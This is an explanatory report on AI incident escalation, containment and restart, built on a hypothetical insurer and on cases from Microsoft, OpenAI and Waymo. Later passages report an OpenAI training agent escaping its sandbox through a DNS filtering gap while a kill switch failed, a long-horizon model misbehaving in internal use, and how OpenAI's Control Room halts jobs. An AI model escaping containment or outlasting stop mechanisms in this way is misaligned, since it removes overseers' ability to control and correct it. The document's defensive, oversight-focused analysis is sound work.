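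The record also needs one named owner. The analyst owns it until the head of claims acknowledges it, and a message to a shared inbox does not transfer ownership. If the head of claims does not answer within 15 minutes, the software calls a deputy and then the chief operating officer. The owner must have the power to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An analyst who owns the burst-pipe fault but cannot divert claims is in that position.

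Finally, the analyst compares the findings with the escalation triggers and escalates the record if they meet one. The analyst should ask for a decision, such as whether to send tonight's water-damage claims to handlers, and state what will happen if nobody decides. The contract manager tells the provider at the same time. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure when to pass information up or down the chain of suppliers, so the contract should specify when to do this.

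### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

The burst-pipe alert was easy to confirm because the fault affected many claims at once. Alerts about single claims are much less reliable. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 claims contain a serious fault, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the sound claims. It finds 9 of the 10 faults and raises about 100 false alarms on the other 9,990 claims. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8%, are real. In general,

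probability that an alert is real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of claims with a fault (the base rate), s the share of faults that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate. When faults are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the share caught:

| Detector | Alerts a day | Real faults among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of sound claims | 109 | 9 | 8% |
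| Catches 100%, flags 1% | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.5% | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| First detector, then a second check with the same error rates | 9 | 8 | 89% |

The second check works so well because it examines 109 claims in which faults are fairly common, instead of 10,000 in which they are rare. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same language model.

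Too many alerts can also cause staff to miss real ones. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts take 18 hours to read. One analyst with an eight-hour day gets through 48, which on average include only 4 of the 9 real faults. Suppose an engineer makes the detector less sensitive, so that it catches 70% of faults and flags 0.2% of sound claims. It now raises 27 alerts. The analyst reads them all in four and a half hours and finds 7 real faults, so the less sensitive detector protects more customers.

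This calculation leaves out fatigue. An analyst who has dismissed eleven alerts in a row will probably read the twelfth less carefully. Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity against workload to get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. The insurer can remove any alert that nobody has acted on in six months, merge alerts about the same claim, and plant known faults in the analyst's queue, as it does to test its handlers.

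### False alarms and human reports at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison of AI incidents with ordinary software incidents. It analyses hundreds of thousands of AI incidents that Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. It compares these with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

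| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Based on the averages, generative AI incidents took 1.72 times as long to mitigate, although the paper also gives the ratio as 1.83. Microsoft does not allow publication of the real times, so readers outside the company cannot tell whether a unit is an hour or a day.

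For the generative AI services, reports from people were less likely to be false alarms than alerts from monitors were. The insurer therefore has no reason to treat a handler's concern as weaker evidence than an automatic alert.

An 11% false-alarm rate is far below the 92% in the insurer's example because the monitors look for different things. One of Microsoft's monitors opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, and such failures are common and easy to verify. A wrong but fluent answer produces no error message. Chen and colleagues found that only 14.5% of the severe incidents they examined in detail involved invalid output, and they note that users often report these.

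They attribute the high share of human reports partly to how new the services were, with 45.9% still in development or preview. The monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. Both gaps may have narrowed since February 2024.

Staff resolved incidents faster when monitors detected them than when people reported them, and had to reassign fewer of them to another team (9.3% compared with 14.3%). A monitor's report includes the name of the failing service and often a link to a troubleshooting guide. The insurer could design its staff reporting form to provide similar details, with fields for the type of claim and the model version. This may save less time than the comparison suggests, because the faults that monitors detect may also be the easiest to fix.

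Low-severity incidents stayed open longest because engineers had more urgent work. The delay does little harm if the rating is right, but a serious fault rated low may wait for weeks. The insurer should re-rate every open alert each week.

All the data come from one company and mostly concern outages, delays and failed deployments, which differ from bad claims decisions. Later evidence consists of individual cases. Users noticed the decline in Claude's answers in 2025 and the Claude Code problems of 2026 before Anthropic's tests detected them. These cases fit the Microsoft result but don't show how often users notice problems first.

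### Weighing a false alarm against a missed fault

An alert that is probably false may still deserve escalation. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, C_false the cost of escalating when there is no fault, and C_missed the cost of failing to escalate a real one. The expected costs are

escalate: (1 − p) × C_false

do not escalate: p × C_missed

Escalating is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

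p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false alarm costs 200 euros in managers' time and a missed fault costs 3,800 euros, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 200 / (200 + 3,800), or 5%, chance that it is real. An analyst should therefore escalate an alert with an 8% chance of being real, even though it is probably false. If a missed fault costs only 800 euros, the threshold rises to 200 / (200 + 800), or 20%, and the same alert falls below it.

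The analyst can often make a better decision by checking again first. If a claim fails the second check in the table, the chance that it contains a real fault is 89%, far above the 5% limit. If it passes, the chance is 0.9%, far below the limit. This check takes ten minutes and makes a doubtful decision easy whichever result it gives, but a check that takes a week would be no use while the harm continues.

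The rule depends on accurate costs, which often nobody knows. If a false alarm costs 200 euros and a missed fault could cost anything from 2,000 to 200,000 euros, the limit lies somewhere between 9% and 0.1%, and an 8% alert could fall on either side. The insurer can then work out how large the loss would have to be to justify escalation. For an 8% alert, it would have to be about 2,300 euros, and a manager may be able to judge whether the loss would exceed that without knowing the exact figure.

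The result also depends on whose costs the organisation counts. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money unless the household appeals, so an insurer that follows the formula but counts only its own costs will ignore the burst-pipe fault. C_missed therefore has to include the customer's loss.

The formula works least well for irreversible harm. Over a thousand small decisions, the benefit of fewer false alarms can make up for an occasional missed fault, but it cannot make up for a death or the permanent loss of privacy when a customer's medical records become public. An organisation could give such harm a very large weight in the formula, but the result would depend almost entirely on the weight chosen. It is more honest to decide beforehand that certain events will always be escalated, whatever their probability.

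Finally, the formula treats each alert separately. If the head of claims receives 109 alerts a day at the 5% limit, the hundredth gets less attention than the first, and a false alarm costs more than 200 euros. The insurer should either recalculate the limit with a higher cost or add a second check before alerts reach the head of claims.

### Four kinds of trigger

Some events always require escalation. A single payment above the agent's limit is enough, because it shows that a control has failed. This kind of trigger is quick and hard to dispute, but it covers only the events that someone anticipated.

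A threshold on a measure, such as the three-sigma limit for refusals, can reveal a fault that nobody foresaw. Crossing it indicates only that something may have changed, so the analyst has to confirm that there is a fault.

A tolerance applies to a harm that the organisation already knows about. Suppose the model misreads some handwritten dates and wrongly refuses four households a day. The head of claims may accept this for a few days while the provider works on a correction and handlers reverse the refusals. Staff may get used to the fault, so once the harm passes the tolerance, someone more senior has to decide what to do.

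The Bank of England's rules on operational resilience are a useful model. Since 31 March 2022, UK banks and larger insurers have had to identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the greatest disruption they could tolerate. Each tolerance must include a length of time, and firms can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. By 31 March 2025, firms had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

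Because these rules require a firm to assume that the disruption has already happened, it cannot justify a long tolerance by arguing that failure is unlikely. The tolerance applies to the service customers receive rather than to any one computer system, so a fault at a supplier counts in full.

The insurer cannot copy the model exactly, because hours without service are a poor measure of AI faults. During the burst-pipe fault, for example, it still answers every claim on time. It therefore sets its tolerance at 20 wrong refusals a day from a known fault, the number handlers can find and reverse within a day, and adds a maximum duration of five days.

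The last kind of trigger is human judgment. A handler who has read several strange refusals may correctly suspect a problem long before it appears on any chart. Staff should be able to escalate without figures, since collecting them is the analyst's job.

| Level | Condition | Kind of trigger | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A measure crosses its control limit | Threshold | Monitoring analyst | 2 hours |
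| 2 | The analyst confirms a fault, or cannot rule one out within 2 hours | Threshold | Head of claims | 2 hours |
| 2 | An employee believes that the system is harming customers | Human judgment | Head of claims | 2 hours |
| 3 | A known fault causes more than 20 wrong refusals a day or lasts more than 5 days | Tolerance | Chief operating officer | 1 hour |
| 3 | The agent exceeds a payment limit or sends one customer's medical report to another | Event that always escalates | Chief operating officer, with the compliance officer | 1 hour |
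| 4 | A letter or call suggests that someone's life is in danger | Event that always escalates | Whoever reads or hears it | Immediately: call the emergency services, then tell the chief operating officer |

The second row prevents an alert from staying in triage indefinitely. "Rule out" can be defined to mean that the analyst closes an alert only if the probability of a real fault is below the limit from the cost rule.

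On the Monday of the burst-pipe fault, the threshold triggers an alert at 18:00. By 19:40 the analyst has found 12 wrong refusals in 20 claims. Even the lowest estimate, 43 wrongly refused households a day, is more than twice the tolerance, so the record skips a level and goes to the chief operating officer, who has until 20:40 to decide. The head of claims hears at the same time and can divert the water-damage claims without waiting for that decision, because escalation does not remove anyone's existing powers. If the claims are diverted before Tuesday's arrive, 72 households will have received a wrong refusal, compared with 720 when the fault lasted ten days. Legal deadlines for telling a regulator apply separately.

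The limits in the table are judgements, and the insurer should test them against its past alerts. They are too low if they would have sent 30 records to the chief operating officer last year and only one needed a decision at that level.

### Small events with a common cause

Some faults never meet a trigger because they appear as separate, minor incidents. Five handlers in different offices might each correct one odd refusal and regard it as an isolated mistake. The insurer needs a rule that adds such events together. For example, several near misses within a week that involve the same type of claim, model version or tool count as one event at the next level up.

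The number of similar events that triggers escalation has to allow for coincidence. If handlers normally log two odd refusals of a given kind each week, chance alone produces five or more in about 5% of weeks. An insurer that tracks 20 kinds of event, each occurring at that rate, and escalates at five would get a false alarm about once a week. Raising the threshold to seven reduces this to about one every eleven weeks.

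The insurer can decide whether to escalate repeated failures by adding up their harm, without settling whether they count as one incident or many. If six related faults each cause four wrong refusals a day, the total is 24, which exceeds the tolerance of 20. Conversely, when one broken tool sets off 300 alerts, they should open a single record with the 300 claims attached, so that the analyst doesn't have to close the same alert 300 times.

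### Raising a concern and overriding a trigger

Human judgment cannot work as an escalation trigger if staff are afraid to report their concerns or expect nobody to listen. Employees may stop speaking up if managers set their doubts aside, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

The insurer should promise in writing that nobody, including contractors, will be penalised for an honest report that turns out to be wrong. Anyone who raises a concern should receive a reply with reasons, within the same deadline as for an automatic alert. People must also be able to report to the compliance officer instead of the head of claims, who is responsible for the results of the process and so has a reason to hope that nothing is wrong. Some reports will waste time, but the 6.6% false-alarm rate for people's reports at Microsoft suggests that the waste can be small.

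An override is a decision to take no action even though a trigger's condition holds. This is sometimes right, as when a hailstorm pushes refusals past their limit for good reasons, and the person who receives the alert can say so. But the decision should belong to the person named in the table, and nobody at a lower level should be able to stop the record from reaching them. Anyone can escalate alone. Nobody can override level 4, and an override at level 3 takes two people, who sign their names, give reasons and set an expiry time of no more than 24 hours.

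Staff in sales or public relations may advise on how to announce a problem, but should have no say in whether it counts as one. If managers override the same trigger nine times out of ten, its threshold is probably wrong. They should change it openly at a review, because a trigger that people routinely ignore gives false reassurance.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. The AI Incident Database includes the case, as *Incident 1375*, because of how the company handled that flag. The dispute is about what people did after the system flagged the account.

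O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automatic flag in June 2025, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public.

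According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees looked at the account and some recommended reporting it, but leadership applied a "higher threshold". TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) also describes a debate among staff.

OpenAI and the people suing it dispute who decided not to tell the police, and why. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on thirty complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it without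 direct knowledge. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

It is also unknown whether a report would have prevented the attack. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the US court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence on causation is there. British Columbia has also sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

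There are real arguments for a high threshold. Many people write about violence in fiction or in anger, and a needless police visit can frighten or endanger someone who has done nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company closes 10,000 accounts a year over violent content and two of those users go on to attack someone. If it reported every account, the police would receive 5,000 reports for each real attacker. The cost rule might still favour reporting, given the harm a missed attack does, but the police could not investigate every report properly.

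The requirement that a threat be "imminent" is harder to defend. The attack came eight months after the review, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. An imminence test suits a police officer who can check on someone again the following week. After OpenAI closed the account, its only way of noticing the user was a detection system, which failed. The company's published explanation mentions no step between closing an account and calling the police, such as a second review after a month or a targeted search for new accounts.

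OpenAI has since changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that a referral no longer depends on the user discussing a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes a separate stage of in-depth investigation for the most serious cases, with structured criteria for rating the risk. The company still notifies the police only when it finds an "imminent and credible risk", so it has mainly changed what counts as evidence of that risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

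According to O'Leary, work on the new criteria began "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. If the criteria were already in use by then, either nobody applied them to accounts the company had already closed, or the search missed this one. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Any organisation that loosens a trigger should also reassess its old alerts. The insurer would check last year's closed records against the new limits and reopen those that now qualify.

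OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. To judge whether the new criteria work, one would also need to know how many accounts the reviewers examined, how many referrals the police found justified, and how many attackers the company had flagged but not reported. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

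## Containing a failing system and restoring service

### Why containment comes before diagnosis

The person who receives an escalated alert usually has to act without knowing the cause. Suppose the insurer's model starts reading dates in the American order in early October. A customer writes 05/10 for damage on 5 October, and the model reads this as 10 May and recommends refusing the claim as reported months too late. The model normally recommends 1,000 refusals a day, 60 of them for late reporting. It now recommends 1,200, of which 260 are for late reporting and 200 are wrong.

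The fault could lie in the provider's latest update, the insurer's prompt or the software that scans the forms, and checking all three might take two weeks. If the model kept running unchanged during that time, it would wrongly refuse another 2,800 claims. Requiring a handler to check the date before any refusal for late reporting goes out would stop the wrongful refusals within a day, wherever the fault lies.

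Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Brennen, who works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system during those weeks.

Acting first has two drawbacks. A hasty change can destroy evidence, so the engineer should copy the logs and settings beforehand, which takes minutes. The alert may also be false, in which case the harm depends on the measure taken. Checking 260 refusals at five minutes each would take handlers 22 hours, while stopping the whole service needlessly would delay thousands of claims.

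OpenAI adopted a strict version of this principle for its research in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

### What the plan and the policy contain

The insurer's one-page containment plan covers three cases. If a fault affects one type of claim, the engineer sends that type to handlers. If nobody can tell which claims it affects, payments continue but every refusal waits for a handler to check it. If the agent has paid money wrongly, the engineer withdraws its permission to pay. Checking all 1,200 refusals would take 100 hours a day, the work of 13 full-time handlers, so the head of claims has to know in advance where those handlers would come from.

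Brennen also lists nine topics that an organisation's response policy should address. The right-hand column shows how the insurer might fill them in.

| Topic | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Who takes part in the response | Analyst, engineer, head of claims, compliance officer and contract manager |
| Who makes decisions during an incident | Head of claims for one type of claim, chief operating officer for the whole service |
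| How to triage | The severity levels and deadlines already set for escalation |
| How to reproduce and verify the incident | Run the affected claims five times on the same model version |
| When to watch and when to intervene | Intervene, unless there may be an attacker and no customer is at risk |
| Custody of affected systems and data | Copy logs and prompts to a store that nobody can edit, and record every access |
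| Communication during and after the incident | One named person writes to customers and briefs the call centre |
| Who is accountable for the response | Chief operating officer |
| Who revises the policy | Compliance officer, after each incident and at least once a year |

A security team may have reason to watch an attacker and learn who they are before closing the way in. That reason does not apply to most AI incidents. Of the 169 publicly reported incidents in In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis, 95% did not involve an attacker. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies let language models act on letters and web pages that may contain hidden instructions, so the share of attacks may now be higher.

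### Measures from mildest to most severe

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) offered an early framework for choosing a measure. It adapts the way cybersecurity teams handle intrusions for use by developers of advanced models, and distinguishes five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting its uses, and shutting it down. A developer can combine them, for example by limiting prompts per hour for everyone except emergency services. A follow-up from the same research programme, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that these corrections depend on thresholds set in advance and on continuous logging.

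A deployer has a similar range of measures. The times below are illustrative.

| Measure | What must be ready | Time to take effect | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Storage, and approval to keep more personal data | Minutes | The fault continues |
| Human approval | A queue, and handlers with time to work through it | An hour | Delay, and approval without reading |
| Fewer permissions | A separate switch for each of the agent's tools | Seconds to minutes | Half-finished tasks |
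| Narrower use | Software that can route claims by type | Minutes | More work for handlers; false confidence if the fault is wider |
| Earlier version | The old model, prompt and settings, with their test results | Minutes to a day | Old faults return |
| Fallback | Up-to-date rules, and handlers who know the work | Hours | A backlog, and human errors |
| Full stop | A tested switch, and someone on call with the authority to use it | Seconds to minutes | Nobody gets a decision |

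The insurer should start with the mildest measure in the table that it is confident will stop the harm, even if that means skipping rows. That measure may be severe if nobody knows how far the fault extends, and the insurer should relax it as the facts emerge. Extra logging alone is suitable only when the suspected harm is small or easy to reverse.

Returning to an earlier version can be quick. In July 2025, a faulty code change at OpenAI disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. Reversing the change restored both, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Restoring the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 took about a day.

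Restoring the old model may not be enough when the failing system is an agent. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent's later behaviour can depend on stored task lists, permissions and credentials, and on the effects of its earlier actions. If the insurer's agent has saved a note that a customer reported damage in May, the old model will read the same note. The engineer also has to restore or clear the agent's memory, and someone has to find the letters and payments that have already gone out.

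Some measures should start automatically. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this for failures that would move too fast for people to stop. The insurer's payment software, for example, could suspend the agent's permission to pay when the hourly total reaches twice the highest on record. They also recommend manual triggers for cases that the thresholds miss, and mention the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker can pull to halt production. The insurer could let any handler hold one type of claim for two hours, since a mistaken hold of that length does little damage, and let only the chief operating officer and a deputy order a full stop.

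### When stopping is dangerous

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either model by then. They expect withdrawal to become harder as customers build models into their work, and warn that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

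The insurer's fixed rules and handlers can together process, say, 6,000 claims a day. Stopping the system completely would leave 4,000 claims a day without a decision, or 20,000 after five days. If handlers could then clear 2,000 a day on top of their normal work, the last of these customers would wait another ten days. To prevent 200 wrong refusals a day, the insurer would delay 4,000 other claims a day, some of them from families without heating. Requiring human approval for late-reporting refusals would prevent the same wrong refusals with hardly any delay.

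The capacity to process claims manually also shrinks over time. After two years with the model, experienced handlers may have left, and their replacements may only ever have confirmed the model's recommendations. If capacity falls to 4,000 claims a day, five days without the model would leave a backlog of 30,000. Nobody notices the decline while the model works, which is one reason to rehearse a shutdown.

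Handlers already decide 200 claims a day from scratch to estimate the error rate. If all 50 handlers share this work equally, each decides four claims a day, which can help preserve their skills. The insurer also has to update the fixed rules whenever a policy changes, even when the rules are not in use.

Some organisations may have no workable fallback. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a fallback can be riskier than limiting the AI system's role from the start, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example. It is better to discover the lack of a fallback before deployment, when the organisation can still give the system a smaller share of the work.

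### Counting and correcting the wrong decisions

If the insurer takes three days to detect the date fault and one more to contain it, the number of cases to find and correct is

wrong decisions per day × (days to detect + days to contain) = 200 × (3 + 1) = 800

Detecting the fault after one day would spare 400 customers, and containing it in two hours instead of a day would spare about 183. The formula assumes a constant rate, so if a fault spreads gradually, as when a provider updates its servers one group at a time, the insurer has to calculate the number of customers affected each day and add up the results.

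To trace the 800 customers, the analyst first has to decide how far back to search. The fault may have begun before anyone noticed the first strange refusal, so the search should go back to the last time the system is known to have read dates correctly, such as the last weekly run of the old test claims. If the log records the model version and settings for each decision, the analyst may be able to find the exact hour the fault began.

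Next, the insurer narrows the search to claims refused for late reporting, which make up 1,040 of the 4,800 it refused in four days. Reading these takes about 87 hours, compared with 400 hours for all 4,800. But the misread dates may also have caused refusals for other reasons, for example by placing the damage before the policy began, so handlers also read a random 300 of the other 3,760. If none contains a misread date, the true share is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to about 38 missed customers. If they find even one, the insurer should widen the search. It should also check claims it paid, since a misread date can lead it to pay a claim it should have refused.

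Handlers then decide the affected claims again, without using the faulty version or seeing its recommendation. The insurer should not wait for customers to appeal. Paying a claim may not undo all the harm, because the refusal may have raised the price of the customer's next policy or been recorded in a database that other insurers use. Each case needs a record of the new decision, the payment, the corrections to other records and the letter to the customer. If the letter comes back undelivered, the case stays open until someone has tried another way to reach the customer.

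### Depending on a supplier

A deployer that buys its model can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it. Even a pinned version, one fixed by date or number, lasts only until the provider retires it. If the insurer needs six weeks to test a replacement and four to introduce it gradually, it needs more than ten weeks' notice. It should also avoid moving every claim to a new version on the old one's last day, because it could not go back if the new version failed.

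The provider may also restrict the model in response to an incident elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to secure the right to do this in their contracts, and to agree fallback plans with customers whose work is safety-critical. Such a clause protects the developer, so the insurer must negotiate its own protection. Besides notice of changes and a night-time contact, it should ask for notice of retirements, immediate notice of emergency restrictions, and access to the old version for a fixed period after each new release. It also needs logs of its own requests, which the provider must preserve when asked.

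A backup model from a different supplier is more independent than a second model from the same supplier. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services slowed badly or failed for more than four hours after an internal change to its monitoring software (OpenAI, 2024). A customer that had planned to switch from one OpenAI model to another would have had no reliable fallback. A shorter disruption in March 2026 affected several OpenAI models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

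Most claims can wait four hours, so outages like these would not justify paying for a second supplier. A second supplier is more useful when the first model stays faulty for weeks or becomes unavailable. The second model has to be ready beforehand, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. The insurer could send 200 claims a day to both models and act only on the first one's recommendations, which would build a baseline for the second. The insurer should also check whether both suppliers use the same cloud host.

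An insurer that runs an openly published model on its own servers avoids some of this dependence, since nobody can withdraw its copy. But it has to find and correct faults without a provider's help.

### Waymo's freeway pause

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company said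 the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo paused its US freeway operations but kept its city service running. Only five of its 13 areas had freeway rides, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company could contain the problem by narrowing use because it was able to separate freeway routes from street routes. Passengers could still travel, though more slowly. Waymo also went further than California required by including Arizona, Texas and Florida, where its cars could meet the same kind of construction zone.

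The pause came six days after the first incident, and only when the regulator acted. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, so those steps had not solved the problem. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work.

### OpenAI's training pause

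On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. It exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which were under development and not in public service. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the company's API kept running, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports, so the pause does not show how customers would cope without a model.

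*接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the job ended only after two and a half hours. Under the procedures announced in August, staff should have paused the job within half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, which may explain the delay. An organisation that has never tested its stop mechanism does not know how long it would take to contain a failing system.

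In November OpenAI described a central way to halt its research systems. Its *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. Public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

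The insurer can build a similar check into the software that executes its agent's tool calls. If the agent's 30,000 consequential actions a day are spread evenly over 24 hours, it performs about 12 in 35 seconds and more than 3,000 in two and a half hours. Refusing by default is right for payments, but any failure of the stop system then causes an outage, so the refused claims should go straight to the fallback.

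### Conditions for restart

While its training was on hold, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Confidence is hard for anyone else to check, and with a backlog of 20,000 claims, the insurer could easily feel confident too soon. It should write down before an incident what evidence it will require to restore service.

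The organisation first needs to understand the cause, or at least know which cases the fault can affect and be able to keep them away from the model. The insurer may never learn why the model began to swap days and months, but it can remove the ambiguity by having its own software rewrite every date in a format like "5 October" before the model sees it. According to 北京商报, OpenAI decided not to restart the training run behind the September escape and instead to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task.

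The fix then has to work on the cases that failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. A model built for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. It later replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to clear some stuck processes with a command that ends every process it has permission to end. Another company might have rated that as more severe, so someone outside the repair team should do the rating.

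For the insurer, the failing cases are the 800 wrong refusals. If the corrected system gets all of them right, the failure rate on claims like these is probably below 0.4%. Testers should also add new claims with handwritten dates, dates without a year and dates in the middle of a sentence. They should rerun the 2,000 old claims too, in case the repair has broken something else.

The model should return to service gradually. OpenAI put its long-running model back into use on a restricted basis, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Jönsson and colleagues recommend introducing any AI application in stages, with thresholds for moving to the next stage set in advance, and the same method suits a restart. The date fault originally affected 2% of claims. If it were still fully present, the first 500 claims would contain about ten wrong refusals, and handlers who read every refusal would almost certainly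 see some. If the repair had removed only nine-tenths of the fault, those 500 claims would contain one wrong refusal on average, with a 37% chance of none. With 2,000 claims, that chance falls to 2%. A first day without wrong refusals is therefore not enough evidence to return all 10,000 claims to the model.

During these stages, the insurer should monitor the system more closely by running tests daily instead of weekly and having handlers read every refusal based on late reporting. It can return to normal monitoring after a fixed period without a related fault, such as four weeks.

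Finally, a named person has to approve the restart on written evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached. The insurer's risks are smaller, so a few pages would do, covering the cause, the test results, the remaining doubts and the plan for each stage.

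The head of claims should not approve the restart alone, because the backlog gives them a reason to hurry. O'Brien and colleagues describe how vaccine trials dealt with the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. After a participant fell ill, an independent safety board could recommend that the trial resume, stay stopped or restart slowly with more testing, and regulators reviewed its advice. The process was cumbersome, and AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. The insurer can get much of the benefit by requiring signatures from the chief operating officer and the compliance officer. The approval should also state what would reverse it. For example, two wrong refusals for late reporting in one day would send all such claims back to handlers without another meeting.

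## Legal duties to monitor and to report incidents

While the insurer is containing a fault, it may have to report the fault to an authority, sometimes within hours. Whether it has to report depends on who built the system, what people use it for and what kind of harm followed.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its main monitoring rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems with certain listed sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of the stand-alone systems, which include software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

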